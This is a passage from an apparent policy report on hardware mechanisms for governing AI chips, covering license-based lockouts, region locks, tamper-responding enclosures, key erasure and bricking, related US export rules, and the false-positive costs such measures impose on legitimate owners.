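Most lockout designs derive from two reports published in January 2024. CNAS proposed an operating license that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and compared it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The RAND report described a similar mechanism, which it called offline licensing.

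CNAS had in mind violations that a chip can't detect, such as an owner buying it in breach of export rules or a user refusing a legally required inspection. The regulator learns of the violation some other way and declines to renew the license. A lockout can therefore enforce a decision based on any kind of evidence, including a customs file or an inspector's visit.

CNAS suggested starting with a firmware update for exports to countries where smuggling is likely, then strengthening the hardware in later chip generations. Petrie's two designs roughly match these stages. The first uses firmware and the second uses new circuits, but neither has been built.

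### A license check in firmware

Petrie intended the 2024 design as the simplest version that could work on existing chips. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a license number, and permits a set number of clock cycles. After the usual signature check on its firmware, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
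3. If no license passes, it reports that it has none, asks for more, and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, it records the license number in memory that is hard to alter, and then adds the permitted cycles to its usage allowance.
5. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, it halts and returns to the first step.

A chip with a spare license would barely pause at the last step, so it locks only when it has none left. In step 4, the chip uses up the license before it loads the allowance, so the owner loses a license if the power fails between the two actions. The reverse order would let an owner cut the power at the right moment and use the same license again.

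Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The lock would probably be simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter because it doesn't have to detect what the chip is computing.

The main inconvenience for honest owners is losing their remaining allowance whenever the chip powers off. With Petrie's 6.8-day sample license, a shutdown at a random moment wastes 3.4 days of permitted use on average, which hardly matters if the regulator replaces licenses freely. The more serious problem is that every restart uses up a license, and perhaps one of the chip's few spare fuse bits with it. If each restart does use a bit, a chip with 100 spare bits that restarts every two weeks would run out in less than four years, after which no license could unlock it. Longer licenses wouldn't help, because each restart uses one up regardless of its length.

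Petrie's alternative for chips without suitable memory would avoid this. The chip generates a request containing random data each time it starts, and the regulator signs it. The chip doesn't need a record of old licenses, but it has to send a message out at every start.

The design can also lock out an honest owner in other ways. Because license numbers can only go up, an owner who loads license 12 before license 11 can never use license 11. Petrie also suggests using several meters that check one another, and says a mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license. A chip with one faulty meter might then lock repeatedly.

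A flaw in one signed version of the firmware can also undermine a firmware lock, because chips that never update can keep running that version. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, which would work on established companies but not on holders of smuggled chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check happens in one place, so an attacker with laboratory equipment has a single target. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each has its own usage allowance and checks its own licenses. Each also does a small job that the chip needs, such as computing part of an addition or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that job.

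To renew, a block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. A nonce has 128 bits, so it will practically never repeat. The owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, who signs it and returns the result as a license. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.

The signature checker takes up most of each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, so Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie expects the harder part to be fitting the blocks into the chip's layout.

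The number of messages could also be a problem. At 16 bytes per nonce, Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip covers only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, a chip would send 160 kilobytes per renewal. If a million such chips renewed weekly, the authorizer would have to produce 10 billion signatures a week, or about 16,500 a second. Ordinary servers can do that, though the specialized devices that protect signing keys are often slower. Combining all of a chip's nonces into a single value for the authorizer to sign would reduce the load, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that the value included its own nonce.

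Blocks would also run out at different times, because each block's allowance falls as that block performs operations. The owner would have to renew before the busiest blocks run out, even if most blocks have plenty left.

Ansari compares this design with the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose, in which one extra processor does all the checking. A single processor is easier to shield, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has worked out how much the chip would slow down if that processor handled all the data going in and out. The blocks have no common shield, but defeating all of them is much harder than defeating one processor.

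### What the redundancy does to reliability

Adding security blocks makes a chip harder to attack but less reliable for an honest owner. An attacker has to defeat nearly all of the blocks, but a single block that locks by mistake can spoil the owner's whole computation. Redundancy in other machines usually improves reliability, because the machine keeps working when a part fails.

Suppose each block has a one-in-ten-million (10^-7) chance per year of failing in the locked position, and that blocks fail independently. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have a (1 − 10^-7)^10,000, or about 99.9%, chance of getting through a year without such a failure, so about 0.1% of chips would lock by mistake each year. Nobody has built these blocks, so the true failure rate is unknown.

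One locked chip can halt an ordinary training run, so even a rate of 0.1% matters. The table shows the same calculation for a cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming that it saves its progress every hour and takes ten minutes to swap in a spare chip. Each failure then delays training by 40 minutes on average.

| Yearly chance that a block locks by mistake | Chips locked per year | Average time between stoppages | Computing time lost |
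|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10 | 37 days | 0.08% |
| 10^-7 | 100 | 3.7 days | 0.8% |
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | 9 hours | 8% |

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rough idea of how much of this loss owners would accept. They guess that a burden becomes significant when it raises costs by 1–2% in typical conditions, or by 5% if regulations require the mechanism. By that standard, a failure rate of 10^-7 would be tolerable but 10^-6 would not. A cluster that could keep training without the failed chip would lose much less.

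A license can't fix a broken block, so the owner would have to replace the chip. Designers could let a chip switch off the area around a faulty block and keep working, much as manufacturers already sell chips with some defective cores disabled. A chip that could survive one such failure would lock only after a second block failed. At a failure rate of 10^-7 per block, about one chip in two million would lock each year. However, an attacker who defeated only some of the blocks could then use part of the chip.

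Failures may not be independent, either. A design flaw in the blocks, or in the part of the chip that delivers their licenses, could lock every chip of that model at once. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers use to test other circuits to reduce the risk. Petrie also recommends including several kinds of block with different cryptography, so that breaking one algorithm doesn't unlock the chip. But every kind has to work for the chip to run, so each added kind is another possible cause of a mistaken lockout.

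### Locking by region

A chip can also lock after failing a location check, which O'Gara and colleagues call geolocking. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, the chip contacts a trusted landmark server and goes into a restricted mode if it can't show that it is in a permitted place. The chip itself measures how long the reply takes, so it doesn't have to identify itself to the landmark. The chip's holder can slow or block the reply, but that would only lock the chip.

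An honest owner's chip can lock if it is too far from a landmark. To prove that a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of a landmark, the reply has to arrive within 6.7 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel there and back. But signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight. If the cable route is one and a half times the direct distance, only chips within about 440 kilometers would pass, even before counting the time the equipment takes to respond. A chip 800 kilometers away would lock despite being inside the permitted area. O'Gara and colleagues list the rate of false positives as an open question.

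The location checks now under discussion in Congress would not lock the chip. Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies also relies on people to respond, and the company will send inspectors for on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). However, a region lock could use the same measurements as a location check, so a country that accepts the checks may worry that a later firmware update will add a lock.

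Supporters of location verification point to phones as a precedent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that a stolen iPhone can be disabled remotely. The comparison works well for a stolen accelerator, whose owner would also want it locked. It works less well when an owner has moved its own chips, because the lock would then work against the owner.

### Keeping some uses available

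Regulators could withhold licenses from everyone at once if a new danger appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing among the tools for its "pause button" on very large training runs. But if every chip needs a license for all work, the pause would also stop the chips used by hospitals, weather services, and companies that only run finished models.

The baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues propose would prevent this. They compare it to a "bill of rights", because a chip could still run the computations on its permitted list even if the authority refused to renew its license. If the ruleset included common scientific simulations as well as popular AI models, an outage at the licensing authority would also affect far fewer chips.

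The exemptions for small clusters and approved programs are hard to define. To treat its cluster as small, a chip has to confirm both that few chips are nearby and that little data leaves the cluster. The second condition matters because separate groups can do a lot together over slow links, as the training of Covenant-72B over the internet showed. Approving a model is risky because the approval can't be revoked, and people may discover how to misuse the model only after its release. Petrie and colleagues also warn that if individual governments could sign their own programs as safe, they could undermine an international agreement.

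Petrie and Aarne suggest another kind of baseline, in which an unlicensed chip runs any program at reduced speed. They acknowledge that the speed is hard to choose, because the restriction achieves little if the speed is too high and has nearly the same effect as locking the chip if it is too low.

A baseline ruleset suits a treaty on training much better than export controls. Under a treaty, governments may not mind if a country runs approved models on unlicensed chips. But a smuggler's customer may want the chips for that purpose, and chips that can run popular models indefinitely would still be worth a lot of money. A full lockout is more effective for diverted chips.

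### What happens to a running job

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a run can resume from. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves one every hour, a lockout at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $100,000. The idle chips then cost $200,000 per hour, so an eight-hour lockout would cost $1.7 million in total. An honest owner therefore benefits more from a quick way to restore the license than from frequent checkpoints.

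Lockouts caused by an expired license should be the easiest to prepare for because the chip counts down to them. If software can read the meter, it can warn the operator a day ahead and save a checkpoint in the last few minutes. Petrie's firmware procedure doesn't include a warning, but one would be easy to add. A region lock or a tamper alarm can come without notice, so the chip needs to wait briefly before locking if the owner is to save anything.

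The lock also has to let the owner copy data off the chip. Chips usually send checkpoints to the host computer over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, and O'Gara and colleagues list traffic on that connection among the things a license could meter. If the lock blocks that traffic, the owner can't retrieve the latest results from the chip's memory. A designer could let a locked chip send out the data already in its memory but not compute anything new.

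Depending on the design, a job might be able to continue where it stopped once the chip's authorization is renewed. Under the firmware design, the whole chip halts together, so its memory should stay intact while the power is on. With security blocks, one block's authorization might run out early and cause errors before the rest of the chip stops, and those errors could be saved in a checkpoint. It would be safer to halt the whole chip as soon as any block's authorization runs low, and to restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

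A lockout may also stop work that belongs to other people. An H100 can be divided among up to seven users, and their jobs would all stop if the cloud company let the license lapse.

### Unlocking a chip without the internet

A lockout stops the AI chip but not the server around it. The server's ordinary processor can still go online, fetch a license and pass it to the chip, so most owners could use the chip again as soon as the authority approved their request.

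The owner of an air-gapped site can carry licenses in by hand. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so that licenses could come in without anything leaking out through it. This would suit the 2024 firmware design, whose licenses the regulator can prepare in advance.

It wouldn't work with the random nonces in the 2025 design, because they have to leave the site first. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the nonces take up 16 gigabytes per renewal. Someone could take them off the site on a small drive, but random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so nobody could tell by inspecting the drive whether it also contained part of a secret model. A power cut during the trip could also make the nonces useless, because blocks that hadn't stored them would generate new ones when they restarted.

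One of Petrie's alternative blocks would make this easier. Instead of a random number, it uses its permanent identity number combined with a count of the licenses it has used. Petrie proposed it because it is hard to verify that a random number generator works properly. An authorizer that knows both numbers could work out the next nonce without receiving data from the chip, so it could send licenses in through a data diode. The owner could then collect licenses in advance, so the regulator would again need a way to limit stockpiling.

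## Erasing keys and disabling the chip permanently

A locked chip is still intact, and whoever holds it can spend months trying to defeat the lock. The harshest responses therefore erase the chip's secret keys (zeroization) or make it permanently unusable (bricking). Proposals often group the two, but a chip can lose its keys and still compute, and a technician with the right file can restore some chips that appear bricked.

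### Four things a chip can lose

| What the chip loses | Effect | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of working memory | Unsaved work disappears | The owner, from a checkpoint |
| Keys to stored data | Models and data saved on the device become unreadable | Only someone with a backup |
| Identity key | The chip can't prove which chip it is or what it is running | The maker, by installing a new key |
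| Ability to start | The chip does nothing | The maker, if only the startup code is gone; nobody, if the chip has blown its fuses |

An H100 could overwrite all 80 GB of its working memory in about 27 milliseconds, since it can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from that memory. Turning off the power also clears the memory, but the contents take a moment to fade, and longer in the cold, so a careful design doesn't rely on cutting the power.

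Overwriting a 2-terabyte model at 5 GB/s would take nearly seven minutes, and a thief could unplug the drive first. Devices therefore usually encrypt everything on the drive and keep the 32-byte key in a small memory that they can clear almost instantly. The maker can't undo the erasure because it never had a copy of the key. An owner with a backup in another building loses very little, and the chip can generate a new key for new data.

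Erasing a chip's private identity key doesn't necessarily stop the chip from computing. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a chip needs no secret of its own to check a license, so one that had lost only this key could keep using its saved licenses. It would stop when they ran out if the regulator required attestation before issuing more. Erasing the key mainly prevents someone from copying it and passing off another machine as the original chip.

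The maker can give the chip a new identity only if the chip has somewhere to store it. Each fuse can change only once, so replacing a key stored in fuses requires spare fuses. The maker should also inspect the chip first, since a new key would lead others to trust hardware that someone may have altered.

Startup code is usually the same signed file on every chip of a given model. If a chip erases its copy, a technician can load another, and so can an offender who gets the file from a second chip. Erasing the code is therefore a weak way to disable a chip permanently, unless each chip encrypts its own copy with a key that it also erases. Even the maker cannot reverse blown fuses inside the chip's circuits.

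### How a chip detects that someone is breaking in

A tamper-responding enclosure is a sealed case that erases keys when someone tries to get inside. Most versions work roughly like this:

1. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, so that a drill or saw would probably cut it.
2. A circuit keeps measuring the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if anyone disturbs it.
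3. Other sensors look for lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes, extreme temperatures and rapid changes in temperature.
4. If a reading is abnormal, the circuit clears the small memory that holds the keys.
5. A battery keeps all this running when the device has no other power.

Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

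They also describe an enclosure that wouldn't need a battery. The conductor's electrical properties vary slightly between enclosures, and the chip could calculate its secret key from them each time it starts. Drilling into the enclosure would change the measurements, and the chip could no longer produce the key. But calculating the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. To stop the chip from computing, the lost key would also have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. An offender who got one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee could leak it.

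Cooling is harder for AI chips than for the small security devices that use such enclosures today, because some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts, and that heat has to pass through the sealed wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, the pipes inside could form a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

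Designers also have to choose how many chips to put in each enclosure. A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't depend on the details of one accelerator. But nobody should open it for repairs, and if each of its 72 chips had a 3% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 89%, so the rack would need spare chips from the start. A false alarm would also affect all 72 chips, and if the response destroyed them, replacing them at $40,000 each would cost $2.9 million.

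### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, which store keys and use them without revealing them. One common type of module is the hardware security module, which banks and certificate authorities use to sign messages. The standard has four levels, and tamper response becomes important at the top two.

AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a tamper response means immediately erasing all of the module's unprotected secrets, such as unencrypted keys. Level 4 requires the module to detect and respond to tampering anywhere on its enclosure, so drilling through a wall must trigger the response, as well as opening a cover.

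The standard also covers temperature and voltage extremes, whether accidental or deliberate, because a circuit outside its normal operating range can malfunction in ways that weaken its security. A Level 3 module must either have built-in protection against these conditions or pass rigorous tests showing that they don't compromise it. A Level 4 module must have both the built-in protection and defenses against deliberately caused faults.

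A module with built-in protection can respond to an extreme temperature by shutting down instead of erasing its keys. Governed chips should do the same, because a broken cooling system could overheat thousands of them within hours. After the repair, the owner could restart chips that had shut down, but the maker would have to issue new identity keys to the whole data center if the chips had erased theirs.

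Any device of this kind can erase its keys by accident. A dead battery, a very cold cargo hold or a technician who opens the wrong cover can look like an attack. Careful owners of hardware security modules keep encrypted backups of their keys on another device, so an accidental erasure causes an outage but no lasting loss. An AI company can protect its model keys in the same way, but a backup can't restore a destroyed chip.

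FIPS 140-3 is designed to protect secrets, so a module that erases them meets the requirement even if someone later sets it up again. A governed chip may also have to stop computing, which the standard doesn't cover. Petrie and colleagues point out that no existing standard specifies tamper protection suitable for AI chips.

In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating, all from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably get into the best current enclosures, but they can't say how much it would cost per device.

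### From erasing secrets to destroying the chip

The sealed device that Petrie and colleagues propose belongs to a family of designs called flexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that bypassing the chip's checks always leave the chip permanently inoperable. In the 2025 version, tampering would always erase the secrets on the AI chip and on the second processor that enforces the rules, including the key that signs reports, but blowing a large number of microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip would be optional.

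Petrie and colleagues also suggest a makeshift version for early systems, which might rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. If the sensors detected unauthorized access, the system would wipe its memory and could wipe its boot code. This would protect a model from theft and could be ready much sooner than a custom enclosure. It would do less to keep an offender from using the chip, since reinstalling a copy of the boot code might make the chip work again.

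Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do permanent damage:

- Large capacitors would charge during normal operation and send a destructive surge into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so it would suit equipment that already exists.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start out disconnected and join permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they are in a certain pattern. This would be very effective, but the maker would have to include them in the original design.
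- Nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, would sit on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignited it. This is the most experimental option, and airlines and data-center insurers might well object to it.

An offender could wait for the battery to die and then open the case while the sensors were off. To prevent this, the 2024 memo suggests a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that losing power would destroy the chip.

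If a chip destroyed its circuits when its battery died, it could be stored only as long as the battery lasted. A 1.2 amp-hour battery would last nearly seven years if the sensors drew 20 microamps, but only about 500 days at 100 microamps. An honest owner who left spare chips in a warehouse for two years could find them destroyed. A better rule would erase the keys when the battery dies but leave the circuits intact. The chip would then have to go back to its maker, and an offender who had waited for the battery to fail would find no keys inside.

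### The US rule on seizure and tampering

Petrie and colleagues suggested that export rules could require tamper responses in case a foreign government seized the chips. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The framework would have restricted chip exports to most of the world while letting approved companies, called validated end users, build data centers in many of the restricted countries. Paragraph 14 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations listed the physical security conditions.

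Those conditions didn't require a chip to erase or disable itself. In paragraph 14(c), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked only for "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips". A company might have met that with guards, agreements with the host government and an emergency plan. Paragraph 14(d) came closer. It called for software and hardware mechanisms "to detect and defeat tampering", but let the company choose them. A company that broke the conditions could have lost its approved status or its access to more chips. A later tamper-response rule could have built on these paragraphs.

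The framework never reached that stage. BIS gave companies until January 2026, a year, to comply with paragraph 14, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the framework. The text stayed in the federal code, where BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still appeared in August 2026. On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the framework and confirmed that the agency had never enforced it.

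The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule removes most of the framework. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the program for validated data centers among the deleted parts. The new rule relies mainly on export licenses and checks on customers.

### Designs with nothing to erase

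A chip has to erase its secrets because an attacker who reads them could impersonate the chip or decrypt its data. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this problem for licensing because its thousands of security blocks hold only the authorizer's public key, which doesn't need to be secret.

The response to an attack can then be much milder. Petrie suggests that a block could detect the electrical disturbances that attackers use to make a circuit skip a check, and reset its own usage allowance to zero. After a false alarm, the owner would only need a new license, though they might lose some work. The blocks wouldn't protect a customer's model, so a chip that stores valuable data would still need keys that it can erase.

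Some of Petrie's alternative blocks store secrets, in case someone breaks the public-key cryptography. One shares a 256-bit key with the authorizer, and another shares 10,000 random bits. Petrie mainly protects these secrets by giving each block a different one, so that reading one secret doesn't unlock the other blocks.

The public-key design moves the risk of permanent damage to the authorizer. If someone destroyed every copy of the authorizer's private keys, nobody could issue another license. The matching public keys are part of the chips' wiring and can't be replaced, so every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private keys in several places. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage from a theft, but this would also limit the damage from a lost key.

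Under the 2024 firmware design, a chip whose usage meters disagree loses its current license, which is perhaps the mildest response that Petrie calls "destructive." With Petrie's sample license, the owner loses at most 163 hours of permitted use, worth about $330 at $2 an hour. Replacing a $40,000 chip would cost more than 100 times as much. The same paper rates tamper-proofing that destroys the chip as a feature of medium importance and reserves it for physical attacks.

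### When permanent damage makes sense

Destroying a chip achieves more than locking it only if the holder could eventually defeat the lock. A physical attack is the clearest reason to destroy the chip, because it shows that someone is trying. Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering can discourage someone who needs to keep an attack secret. Such an enclosure would not deter a government that has openly abandoned a treaty. That government's earlier promises about how it would use its chips are credible only if breaking into the chips destroys them.

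Destruction also makes failed attacks expensive. An attacker can keep trying on the same chip if a failed attempt only locks it again. But if each failure destroys the chip and one attempt in five succeeds, the attacker needs five chips on average to get one that works, which comes to $200,000 at $40,000 per chip. The attacker would end up with the same computing power as if every chip ran at one-fifth speed. These losses shrink as the attacker gets better, and a government could afford to practice on hundreds of chips before starting on the rest.

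None of this justifies bricking a chip because its license has lapsed. The chip has already stopped working, and its enclosure would still respond if someone later tried to break in. Bricking it earlier would help only against an attack that the enclosure fails to detect, and an honest owner who missed a renewal would lose the chip. If the enclosure is that unreliable, it would make more sense to build a better one.

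An unanswered ping is even weaker grounds, since it may mean only that a cable has failed. A rule that erases a key after one missed reply would eventually erase the keys of most compliant chips, as the 5G location research showed. A regulator should have much stronger evidence of an attack before doing anything it can't undo.

Seizure is harder to judge, because soldiers could take over a data center without opening a case, and then no sensor would respond. The owner's most urgent concern would probably be protecting the models. Staff could erase the storage keys as soon as they realized what was happening, and they would lose little if backups existed elsewhere. The chips would lock when their licenses ran out.

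Governments sometimes return what they seize, and a data center that its owner can unlock is worth negotiating over. Destroying the chips as well as locking them would make sense if the new holder could defeat the locks and did not intend to return the machines. Destroying them on command would also require a remote trigger, which Petrie and colleagues deliberately rule out by keeping the tamper response separate from the processor that receives outside messages. Under their design, seized chips would survive until someone tried to open them.

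## False positives and the cost to legitimate users

Any response, from an alert to a blown fuse, will sometimes affect a chip whose owner has broken no rule. Such a false positive can occur even when the test is accurate, as when a check correctly identifies a chip as stolen but its current owner bought it in good faith. The damage depends on the response, how rare offenders are, and how many other chips stop working when one does.

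### How an honest chip fails a check

| Cause | What happens | Chips affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Network delay | A reply reaches the landmark server too late | Often everything at one site |
| Dead server | No license or challenge arrives | Every chip that depends on the server |
| Clock fault | A valid license appears to have expired | One machine, or all machines with the same bug |
| Hardware fault | A meter, sensor or security block gives a wrong result | Usually one chip |
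| Lapsed paperwork | The owner or the regulator misses a renewal | One company's chips, or everyone's |
| Resale | The registry still lists the previous owner | The whole batch |
| Repair | A replacement doesn't match the records | One chip or one pod |

Network delays can last through several checks. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that moves data between accelerators, cites measurements in which slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Those slowdowns happened inside clusters, not on the internet routes that location checks use, but a chip checked every ten minutes would fail seven checks in a row during a similar delay.

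Paperwork errors also happen at companies that handle digital credentials every day. On August 31, 2026, some Microsoft 365 customers lost Outlook's connection to their email. Microsoft confirmed an outage, and *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) inferred from the error messages that someone had forgotten to renew a certificate. In October, GoDaddy withdrew 403,643 website certificates because of an error in its documentation. Browsers then warned visitors about sites where there was no attacker, including government sites, according to *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026). A similar mistake by a licensing authority could lock the chips of compliant owners.

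Resale is hard to track. IAPS describes how Nvidia's chips can pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. It proposes a central registry of owners, but even a good registry would depend on someone reporting each sale. If a university bought 200 used accelerators and the seller never reported the transfer, the chips could fail an ownership check, and the record would look the same as if someone had stolen them.

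Repairs alone are frequent enough that they could cause false positives. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, technicians replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs per year, according to a study that IAPS cites. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 450 replacements a year, each of which would change the list of chips at the site. Other clusters may need many more. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, and many of those failures require repair by the vendor. A broken chip sent to a foreign workshop could also fail a location check if someone powered it on there.

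### Why a good test can be wrong half the time

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000,000 chips, of which 1% are diverted, and its test flags 90% of the diverted chips and 1% of the legitimate ones. The test then raises 9,000 true alarms from the 10,000 diverted chips and 9,900 false alarms from the 990,000 legitimate ones. A flagged chip is therefore slightly more likely to be legitimate than diverted, because legitimate chips outnumber diverted ones 99 to 1.

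The same test is much more informative where diversion is common:

| Share of chips diverted | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A regulator could reasonably take a flag more seriously if the chip was sold through an unknown reseller than if it belonged to an established cloud company. Treating flags differently by country would be less fair. IAPS suggests starting one kind of inspection in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where it considers the risk of diversion high. If the regulator also needed less evidence to lock a chip there, honest companies in those countries would suffer more wrongful lockouts because of other people's smuggling.

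The test in this example is probably more accurate than some real ones. If the 95%-accurate workload classifiers that Ansari cites misclassified 5% of violating chips and 5% of compliant ones, they would raise 9,500 true alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only 16% of the flagged chips would be in violation.

Repeating the test raises the risk of a false alarm if a single failure triggers a response. With a 1% false positive rate and a weekly check, a compliant chip has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

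### Second tests and shared causes

A second test can remove nearly all the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the regulator runs another test with the same error rates on the 18,900 flagged chips. It confirms 8,100 of the true alarms (90%) and 99 of the false ones (1%), so a chip that fails both tests has a 98.8% probability of having been diverted. The second test also misses 900 diverted chips that the first one caught.

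*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) gives a real example of a quick retry. The method identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, since someone with physical access might extract its secret key. A program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs from chip to chip. On 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run matched the fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%. Each run takes about three seconds, so an honest owner would hardly notice a retry.

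The test was small, and given its margin of error, the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5% even with two runs. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to check whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes. A retry helps with random noise because the noise affects each run differently, but if an overheated room changed the fingerprint, a second run three seconds later would probably fail too.

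Shared causes like this can make a second test nearly useless. In the example with 1,000,000 chips, suppose that a server outage causes a tenth of each test's false alarms and makes the same honest chips fail both tests. About 1,070 honest chips would then fail both, instead of 99, and the probability that a chip failing both tests is diverted would drop from 98.8% to 88%. If the outage caused all the false alarms, the second test would clear none of the honest chips that failed the first, but it would still miss some diverted chips. The probability would then be 45%, slightly lower than with one test.

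The second test is therefore more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a location test based on signal delays that could identify a rented GPU's continent but not its location within it. In one run, the delays also matched a wrong location in Europe, which evidence about the machine's network and data center ruled out. A regulator could use the same kind of evidence to clear a chip whose replies had been slow.

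The pattern of failures can also help distinguish faults from violations. If one chip fails a location check and the 71 others in its rack pass, the chip is more likely to be faulty than to have been moved to another country. If every chip that uses a particular landmark server fails in the same minute, the server has probably gone down, unless someone attacked it. The regulator can wait for the server to recover before counting any failures.

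### One wrong lockout among 100,000 chips

Suppose a chip has a one-in-a-million chance per day of locking by mistake. An owner with one chip would wait an average of 2,700 years for a false lock. But if a training job uses 100,000 of these chips, the chance that at least one locks on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^100,000, or about 9.5%. An ordinary training job needs every chip, so it would stop about six times in 60 days.

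O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could cause real problems in a cluster of thousands of chips. However, these clusters already fail far more often than rare false alerts would occur. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, and gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The table compares these rates, assuming eight GPUs per server.

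| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Per million chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 8 | 470 |
| Later Meta job, 32,000 GPUs | 9 | 290 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong lockouts, 100,000 chips | 0.1 | 1 |

Wrong lockouts at this rate would therefore add about one interruption for every 800 that the largest cluster already has. Even at eight times this rate, they would increase interruptions by only 1%.

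This comparison assumes that the cluster can treat a locked chip like a broken one. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby to replace those that fail, but recovery still took up to 10 minutes at the largest scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by restarting only the group of chips that contained the failure while the other groups kept training. The same method would reduce the training time lost to a mistaken lockout.

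If one locked chip stops a 100,000-chip cluster for 10 minutes, the lost time costs about $33,000 at $2 per chip-hour, of which the locked chip accounts for 33 cents. This doesn't include the cost of unsaved work.

A slow chip can be worse than a locked one. In Salpekar and colleagues' runs, a normal training step took about 20 seconds. If one chip dropped to 1% of its speed and the others had to wait for it, a step could take more than half an hour. A locked chip stops the job, so the problem is obvious, but a slow one might go unnoticed for a while. Meta's diagnostic software collects data from every GPU at least every 20 seconds and looks for the one that delays the others, but a smaller company may not have anything comparable. This is another reason to avoid silent throttling.

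Wrong lockouts probably wouldn't be independent of one another, although the 9.5% figure is calculated as if they were. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven machines. *AIReSim* (2026) similarly notes that a small share of servers causes most of the recurring failures. If a few bad chips caused most of the wrong lockouts, the owner could fix much of the problem by replacing them.

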